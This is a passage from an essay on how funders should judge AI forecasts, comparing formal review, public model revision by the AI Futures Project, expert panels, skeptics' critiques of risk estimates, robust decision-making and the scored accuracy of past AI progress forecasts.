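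Supporters of formal rules disagree most about what role governments should have in approving reports. Morse and colleagues would give a council of forty member states the final vote on an annual report. A two-thirds majority could change the text, and any single state could add a footnote of dissent. They expect governments to pay more attention to a document they have approved, and they prefer voting to the IPCC's consensus because an annual report can't wait until every state agrees. Tucker and colleagues regard the IPCC's line-by-line approval as its "sharpest independence problem". They complain that nobody can tell whether the UN panel faces similar filtering, although Bengio says it was advised to keep science and policy apart.

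Whether the IPCC's last stage, government approval of the text, is useful depends on who is funding the work. A finance ministry may find it harder to ignore a risk that its own government has accepted in writing, and that could justify softening some sentences. A private foundation doesn't need any government's agreement, so the stage would only add delay and create pressure to soften statements about the improbable, disputed outcomes that much of its spending is meant to address.

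## The case for open models, public criticism and frequent updates

Under the IPCC's procedure and the Peer Review Bulletin, most of the checking happens before anyone acts on a finding. Many AI forecasters think a forecaster should instead publish quickly, with the reasoning, code and probabilities, and then correct the forecast in public as critics find mistakes and new evidence comes in. They dislike unexplained numbers as much as the supporters of formal rules do, but they doubt that a few chosen reviewers will find more mistakes than public critics will, and they expect a slowly reviewed forecast to be out of date by the time it appears.

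### Reasoning transparency

The best-known written version of the norm comes from a funder. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, described what Open Philanthropy valued in an analysis, starting from the question a reader brings to it: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To help the reader answer, an author states:

- the main conclusions, in a summary that links to the argument for each
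- which considerations did most to produce those conclusions
- how confident the author is in each major claim
- what kind of support each major claim has, such as a careful reading of studies, a quick skim, expert opinion or an intuition
- how the author did the research, including any shortcuts
- the author's expertise, biases and conflicts of interest
- what could change the author's mind
- where to find the data, calculations and code

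The norm has no fixed likelihood scale. Authors may write "plausible" or "likely" about side issues, and Muehlhauser suggests probabilities where they are worth the effort, partly because readers interpret "plausible" differently. One of the examples, from Open Philanthropy's own case for working on AI, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Like the IPCC's separate scales, this format conveys both likelihood and confidence, but it is easier to use in a budget. A program worth funding at any chance above 0.5% can rely on the high-robustness estimate, while one that needs 5% depends on the moderate-robustness estimate.

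The norm also lets authors admit weaknesses in their evidence that a journal article would usually leave out. In one report, Muehlhauser gave cost estimates for sleep research and said they came from vague memories of conversations and could be off by an order of magnitude. Another Open Philanthropy author warned that a view rested on many undocumented conversations. Readers can then give such claims less weight, though they still can't test them.

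Muehlhauser accepts this limit because he thinks full documentation is too much work for most analysts. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, has 125 endnotes. Open Philanthropy also decided against explaining all of its decisions that fully. Its *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* says that near-comprehensive explanation suits GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but isn't an appropriate goal for a foundation that makes its own grants. The norm therefore doesn't apply to forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff discuss only in private.

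### A model that readers can change

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has gone further than most forecasters in inviting criticism of its work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) asked readers to "debate and counter" the scenario, planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives, and linked to a page of bets and bounties. Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed to pay titotal $500 for the mistakes identified in titotal's June 2025 critique.

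Critics need specific claims to dispute, which is one reason the AI 2027 scenario is so detailed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but argues that specific hypotheses are still valuable.

The project's current model runs on a public website where visitors can enter their own assumptions. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published a simplified version with only three inputs: the factor u by which AI now speeds up programmers, the time d in which u − 1 doubles, and the speed-up U that would correspond to an Automated Coder. The wait is then

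d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave medians of 2 for u, five months for d and 20 for U. The wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates, counted from mid-August 2026:

| Input changed | Wait in months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
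| Present speed-up of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, an estimate from the staff surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

The present speed-up matters most here, although someone could in principle measure it today. A skeptic who thinks Anthropic's employees overrate their tools can enter a lower number and see how the result changes.

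Changing the model's three inputs doesn't test its structure. For example, it can't resolve an objection from one reader of the August post, who asked why a large speed-up should imply that a company could do without its programmers. If AI can't do some small but essential part of the job, a company that lays off its programmers produces nothing, however much AI had been speeding them up.

The August post also contains a good example of reasoning transparency. The project used three measures to set the capability level at which coding becomes fully automated: the speed-up of programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three gave similar arrival dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. A footnote adds the caveat that the authors may have chosen inputs to match their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified model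 before setting the inputs for programmer speed-up. Knowing this, readers can give the agreement less weight.

### Revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

The project published four forecasts in less than a year, each with an explanation of what had changed:

| Date | What the authors forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Full coding automation (model's output) | About three to five years later than in the project's earlier model |
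| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder (authors' medians) | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder and later milestones | Slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: from a 50% chance before 2029 to likely in 2027; the other authors also say likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December delay largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. That delay was in the model's output, and the forecasters' own estimates moved by different amounts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists those estimates by date. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to December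 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The project published the list because several newspapers had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians. It conceded that it hadn't prominently displayed the old medians or the new most likely year.

Three months later the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to new models and to better data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year.

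The April post announced a tentative plan for quarterly updates, but the next update came four and a half months later because the authors were busy with another scenario and with changes to the model. That update also clarified what they were forecasting. The project's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as government action to slow AI, while some authors had explicitly assumed no such delays. Readers of the earlier posts couldn't have known which question each author was answering. From August, all the authors forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

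The November revision followed a METR report on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

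Lifland and colleagues said they had rushed the post and it might contain modeling errors, which they invited readers to report. They thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, but METR's wide range deserves more attention than that assurance suggests. Raising the twofold rate to the power of 0.8 gives a speed-up of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top, and a speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising.

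Between updates, the project also grades its old predictions in public. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, and the project uses that estimate to make another forecast. The scenario began in April 2025, so an event it placed at the start of 2027 was 1.75 years away. If reality moves at 75% of the scenario's speed, the event takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75, or 2.33 years, and arrives in mid-2027.

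### Flawed models and stale numbers

Lifland defended the original *AI 2027* timeline model partly by arguing that even a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, because others can criticize it or build on it. The later record gives this argument some support. By August 2026 the forecasters had found that their model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which made very fast progress look too probable. They had also replaced an approximation that would have made the predicted dates too early. Publishing also committed them to an answer that they could later call wrong. They did so in November, although they couldn't settle on why the model had failed.

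Formal review would also have struggled to keep up with these revisions. If a funder had sent the December 2025 model out for a ten-month review, the approved version would have appeared at the end of October 2026 with Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median still in late 2029. But he had already moved that median to mid-2028 in April, and within two weeks of the approved version's release he would have expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. An assessment that took several years, as the IPCC's do, would have missed all four updates.

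Frequent updates don't always help funders, though. A foundation that followed every update would have seen the project's forecast for powerful AI move years later in December and then earlier again in April. If the foundation had stretched out its plans in January and compressed them in spring, it would have paid for two reorganizations. A foundation that read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and nothing afterward would have held a view close to the project's November forecast all along.

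Large revisions can be consistent with good forecasting. When a forecaster gives an event probability p and updates correctly, the squared changes in that probability, added up until the question is settled, should average p(1 − p). A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Kokotajlo's chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had slipped from 25% to 23%. From 23%, the expected total is 0.177. A jump to 35%, the lowest of the authors' November figures, would add 0.014, and a jump to 65%, the highest, would add 0.176, almost the entire expected total. But one jump can't show whether the forecaster overreacted or the event was surprising. A long record of dated probabilities eventually could, but funders can run this test only if the forecasts are published.

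For now, a funder can match the forecast to the decision. The latest forecast may suit a grant that can start next month, while a five-year program should probably rely on one that changes less.

### Panels that organizers score later

Expert panels can also produce numerical forecasts quickly, and they don't depend on one team's model. The most ambitious panel in AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 the institute recruited several hundred computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists, and planned to survey them every month for three years. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too, so their forecasts can be compared with the experts' to see whether expertise makes a difference.

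Each question needs a date and a written rule for deciding the outcome, such as the best score on a named benchmark by the end of a given year. Panelists give a probability for a yes-or-no event and percentiles for a quantity, such as a median and a value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning. The organizers publish the medians, the spread and a summary of the explanations, and score the answers when the dates arrive.

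The Brier score applies to the yes-or-no questions. A common rule for percentiles penalizes misses unequally. If the outcome exceeds a stated 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap, and if it falls short, the penalty is 0.1 times the gap. A forecaster who states 60 therefore loses 9 points if the outcome is 70 but only 1 if it is 50. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the value they think has a 90% chance of exceeding the outcome.

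A panel like this has some of the benefits expected of formal rules, because the questions keep the same wording across surveys and the members answer separately. Asking the same people again shows whether opinion has changed or only the panel's membership has.

Forecasts can be scored soonest on the questions that matter least to funders. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone could predict the same gains and still expect human-level AI much later because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Scoring next year's benchmark forecasts won't settle that disagreement. For distant risks, the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity instead rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would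 say. That encourages careful thought, but it also rewards agreement with a group that may be wrong.

### Who criticizes an obscure forecast?

The November update drew serious critics within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier endorsed most of METR's findings, partly withdrew that endorsement in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli argued that METR had studied the automation of AI research at one company, so its report couldn't show that an AI that excels at research would soon match experts in every other field. This is a strong objection, because people with long timelines usually doubt that step.

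Most forecasts get far less attention than this. The November post drew 62 comments. In June the AI Futures Project had published a forecast of China's progress in the machines that print computer chips, which matters for export controls, and it had drawn seven comments by early October. Comments are a crude measure of scrutiny, but both posts came from the same publisher. A forecast by an unknown author, or one in a foundation's internal memo, will probably get less. Kokotajlo's team chooses to answer its critics, but no rule stops another forecaster from ignoring even a fatal objection.

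Funders could pay for criticism of obscure forecasts that decide large grants. Supporters of openness can also reply that famous forecasts do the most damage when they are wrong, and that a panel can be asked about neglected topics, but paying for criticism is a better answer because neither point covers those obscure forecasts. A hundred bounties of $500 would cost $50,000, or 0.005% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026. Funders could also require the forecasters they support to answer every substantive objection in public within a month. This would apply the Peer Review Bulletin's duty to respond after publication, so it wouldn't cause delays. Openness probably needs at least this one formal rule.

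Outsiders can't criticize evidence they aren't allowed to see, even if they are paid to. Kokotajlo's estimate of the present speed-up drew partly on another researcher's private figure. The November update relied most heavily on METR's report, part of which Anthropic had redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) complained about this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can rerun the project's model themselves, but to learn what happens inside Anthropic they have to trust the few METR staff whom the company let in.

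## The case that these forecasts should not steer spending at all

Reviewers and paid critics can correct a wrong growth rate in a model of computing power. It is much less clear how they would correct an estimated 3% chance of human extinction, because there is little to compare it with. Some skeptics conclude that no rule on wording or review can make such numbers good enough to guide spending. Others object more to the attention forecasts get, because they think funders already know enough to act or that forecasting has changed too few decisions to justify its cost.

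### Three ways to justify a risk estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic that an estimate of extinction risk is right: reasoning from past cases, reasoning from a theory, and asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Reasoning from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events that resemble the one in question. Car insurers have a good one, the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different data might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons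 that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their size and frequency. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, combined with a guess at how much the brain uses. Even if both were right, they would help to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but not the chance of losing control of it.

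The remaining basis for these forecasts is judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates close to zero. The participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates mostly reflect what people believed before the tournament. Under the IPCC's rules, a report could not attach a likelihood term such as "very unlikely" to these estimates either.

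### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a track record could not reveal a forecaster's habit of exaggerating very small risks, even though it might be a reason to trust estimates the forecaster can't explain. They imagine two forecasters. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

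The numbers are this large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each of them separately. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. No human forecaster will answer 100,000 questions, but an automated one could. The habit is therefore detectable in principle, but only for rare events that come in large numbers. Someone who judges rare floods and coups well may still judge AI extinction badly, and AI extinction has no reference class on which to test them.

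Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates. People who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They leave aside reasons for underestimates, on the grounds that the burden of proof should fall on people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

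### How much of the spending this covers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using risk estimates in public policy but accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that limits what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, whereas a foundation giving away a donor's money owes the public much less. Much of the spending that AI forecasts influence is private, so the argument as they state it doesn't cover that spending. Foundations still have reason to worry that the numbers are unreliable.

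Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. Timeline forecasts are therefore easier to defend than risk estimates, but not by as much as it seems. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

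One of their readers raised a problem at least as serious for a funder. A grant's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, which a risk estimate doesn't measure. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody deflects it, then ask what a deflection mission would change. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems do what users want. Two funders who both put the chance of disaster at 5% can still disagree about whether a $10 million grant would lower it.

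Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but was not writing on its behalf, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique, because they complement scenarios and let people see who has been right about AI progress. This argument works well for milestones, but it works for extinction only if skill at predicting progress carries over to predicting disaster, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

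Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader fairly asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Their test would rule out even a cheap safeguard if it were useful only against extinction.

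Two years later, they had changed their view of the technology more than their view of what to do about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. They plan to measure this by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects, because most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

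Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defenses centered on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, partly because they expect people and organizations to change slowly, which would limit how fast AI transforms society. But a funder who moves money from alignment to resilience for this reason is also relying on a forecast that nobody has scored for accuracy.

### Do funders already know enough?

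Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, also wants less attention to forecasts, but thinks the danger is obvious. The group wants an indefinite halt to the development of the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) says that the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a plan is probably bad if it needs changing whenever a forecast moves. Elmore has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones, as if work counted for nothing unless they finished it before the median forecast date.

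A simple calculation supports Elmore's point about this mistake. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving sooner. He concludes that the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the best faster project were worth a third as much as a book that came out in time, Ord should keep writing until the chance of being too late passed two thirds. Most monthly updates wouldn't come close to changing that decision.

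Larger differences in timelines do change decisions, and Elmore's readers listed several examples. Philanthropists have to decide whether to spend now or save. Researchers need to know whether dangerous systems will resemble the ones they can study today. Someone choosing which American party to specialize in influencing should care whether the key decisions will come before January 2029. Even a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast to spend its money. Elmore granted that a good timeline estimate can be worth making, so the remaining complaint is that people discuss small revisions too often.

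### What has forecasting changed?

The 2026 debate over *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was about whether forecasting had justified its grants. The post's author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, roughly estimates that donors in effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For that much money, the author expects results as visible as hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. An employee of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, said it had never received the millions that the post attributed to it, and the author accepted the correction.

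The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute gave the fullest reply. The institute has advised US national security officials and informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, but it can't publish most of the details. In its clearest public example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected most existing AI benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. This partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones, and the funder's public write-up cites the tournament. This modest example shows that a forecast influenced what a funder paid for, but not that the money did more good as a result.

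One critic in the thread made the same distinction about all of the institute's examples, arguing that the institute should show that its forecasts had a good influence on decisions, not just that they had an influence. The chief executive largely agreed. The institute shows confidential case studies to its funders and has targets for prominent citations, but outsiders can't assess the case studies, and citations only measure attention.

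Coefficient Giving has since closed its Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025. That is about 1.6% of its expected AI grants for 2026, so forecasts that made those grants 2% more effective would have been worth the price. But supporters of any research program could make the same argument, and critics are asking for evidence that the forecasts improve grants by that much.

A superforecaster at the charity Founders Pledge took a position between the two. This commenter argued that no important institution would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one, so more precision is worth little. The benefit comes from the work of producing a forecast, such as agreeing on the question and finding out where people disagree. If that's right, a standard that requires forecasters to define their events clearly would help funders more than one that makes their probabilities slightly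 more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI forecasts have too much influence, while critics of forecasting grants complain that the forecasts have too little. Both could be right if the most influential forecasts mostly come from outside the grant-funded panels and platforms. The institute's chief executive cited *AI 2027* and the predictions of Anthropic's CEO as examples of forecasts that had affected careers and public debate.

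### Planning without an agreed forecast

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities to put into it. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, use a method called robust decision-making for such cases. They start with possible plans and look for the futures in which each one fails. The steps in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* are roughly these:

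1. Decision-makers and analysts agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. A computer model calculates how each option performs in a large number of plausible futures.
3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers compare the trade-offs, improve the options and repeat the process until they settle on a plan that rarely fails.

The Scientia article *Dr Robert Lempert* describes how RAND researchers applied the method to the Colorado River Basin's water supply in 2012. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to plan a mix of munitions, which is a spending decision. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes the same approach for AI, with thousands of scenarios instead of probability estimates.

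Decision-makers still need a rule for choosing among imperfect plans. In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

| Option | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 15 years | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Slow project | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Some of each | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The max-min rule picks the option whose worst result is best, here the fast project. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible in the same future. The min-max regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, here some of each project. A review of climate-economy models, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), finds max-min often too conservative and concludes that no method gives policymakers a unique robust answer.

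The table gives no probabilities, but a funder who chooses some of each is spending as if they had estimated the chance of early arrival. By expected value, that option is the best of the three only if that chance is between 33% and 71%. If the table left out the two-year column, the slow project would be best under both rules, so whoever chooses which futures to include has some of the power a forecaster would have had.

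Robust decision-making also needs a model that connects the options to their results. Water engineers can simulate a reservoir in a drought, but nobody has an accepted model of how a grant for alignment research changes the chance of losing control of AI. Analysts would therefore have to guess most of the entries in a real version of the table. The method lets people plan without agreeing on probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing theory still applies.

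### When no plan suits every future

Advocates of robust plans for AI disagree about which plans are robust. Elmore recommends a pause because it would work in many scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on development would probably make things worse in the scenario that Elmore fears most. They disagree about which futures are plausible, and both sides still rely on those judgments when they decline to give a number.

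People who disagree widely about timelines can still support some of the same measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people with opposed forecasts agreed on keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, making developers more transparent, arranging independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly urges the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) makes a similar case for starting to prepare for changes in work. A funder could support all of this without choosing a timeline, but would still have to decide how much to spend and what to give up.

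Ending AI safety spending still requires a judgment about its uncertain benefits. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that money should go to causes with measured benefits and to general emergency preparedness like Finland's. A reader replied that the case for choosing global health programs over AI work is weaker than the evidence for the health programs themselves, because it also depends on the uncertain benefits of AI work. Whoever moves the money is judging those benefits to be smaller. Similarly, a government that turned down the $200 million safeguard, which breaks even at a 0.2% chance of disaster, would be acting as if the chance were lower.

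Supporters of early action add that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let C be the cost of preparing for a disaster that never comes, and L the net loss from being unprepared for one that does. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster exceeds C / (C + L). If L is 99 times C, this threshold is 1%, which lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', so the decision depends on which forecast is used. If L is 999 times C, the threshold is 0.1%, and either forecast justifies preparing.

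Waiting for better evidence can be the worse mistake. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, and the IPCC published its first assessment 94 years later. Ord expects uncertainty about AI to last until the forecast events happen, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

Preparing too early also does harm. If governments restrict the release of open AI models, people lose the use of them, and experts who predict a disaster that doesn't arrive may not be believed the next time. The harm varies so much between measures that a single standard of evidence makes little sense. Training more safety researchers has a small C, so a modest probability is enough to justify it, while halting AI development has a very large C. A funder can apply this rule and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a government shouldn't impose a costly ban on the strength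 of a few experts' guesses.

The argument fails if L has no limit. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, which can make the loss so large that the break-even probability falls almost to zero. Any probability then justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. To avoid this problem, a funder has to cap L, but there is no more evidence for where to set the cap than there is for the risk estimates.

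## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The dates on dozens of AI forecasts have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened. Supporters of formal rules and of open models both assume that AI forecasts contain information worth reporting well, while many skeptics doubt it, at least for estimates of risk. The answer depends on the kind of forecast, because anyone can score a prediction of what AI will be able to do next year once the year is over, but most estimates of catastrophe have no outcome to score them against.

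### The 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress, as did forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

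| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, where lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

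Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across the scored questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

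The tournament is some evidence that forecasts contain information. Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, and the median of their answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group medians did slightly better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend. The rules had an advantage, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A funder who pays for a panel should therefore ask to see the trend line next to the panel's median, and a good reason for any difference between them.

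### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT, so its participants may have missed a change that later forecasters could see. In a survey by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, 421 people forecast 2025 around the start of that year. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their medians with the outcomes:

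| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
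| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's AI forecasts, though they looked only a year ahead. OpenAI's o3 model also raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so the respondents who answered afterward had less progress left to predict. The forecasters did worst on questions about money and public opinion, which also matter to a funder planning for AI's effects on society.

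The newest results come from the institute's LEAP panel. Its second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked several of the panel's forecasts in October 2026. Todd had joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to the International AI Safety Report, the institute's experts gave a median forecast of 75% for 2030, which AI passed more than three years early.

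Other measures ran ahead too:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average panelist. AI scored 53% a year before that date.
- Most panelists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

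Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as a test score exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But early scoring can't explain the largest misses, because AI scored more than double Todd's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast a year before the deadline.

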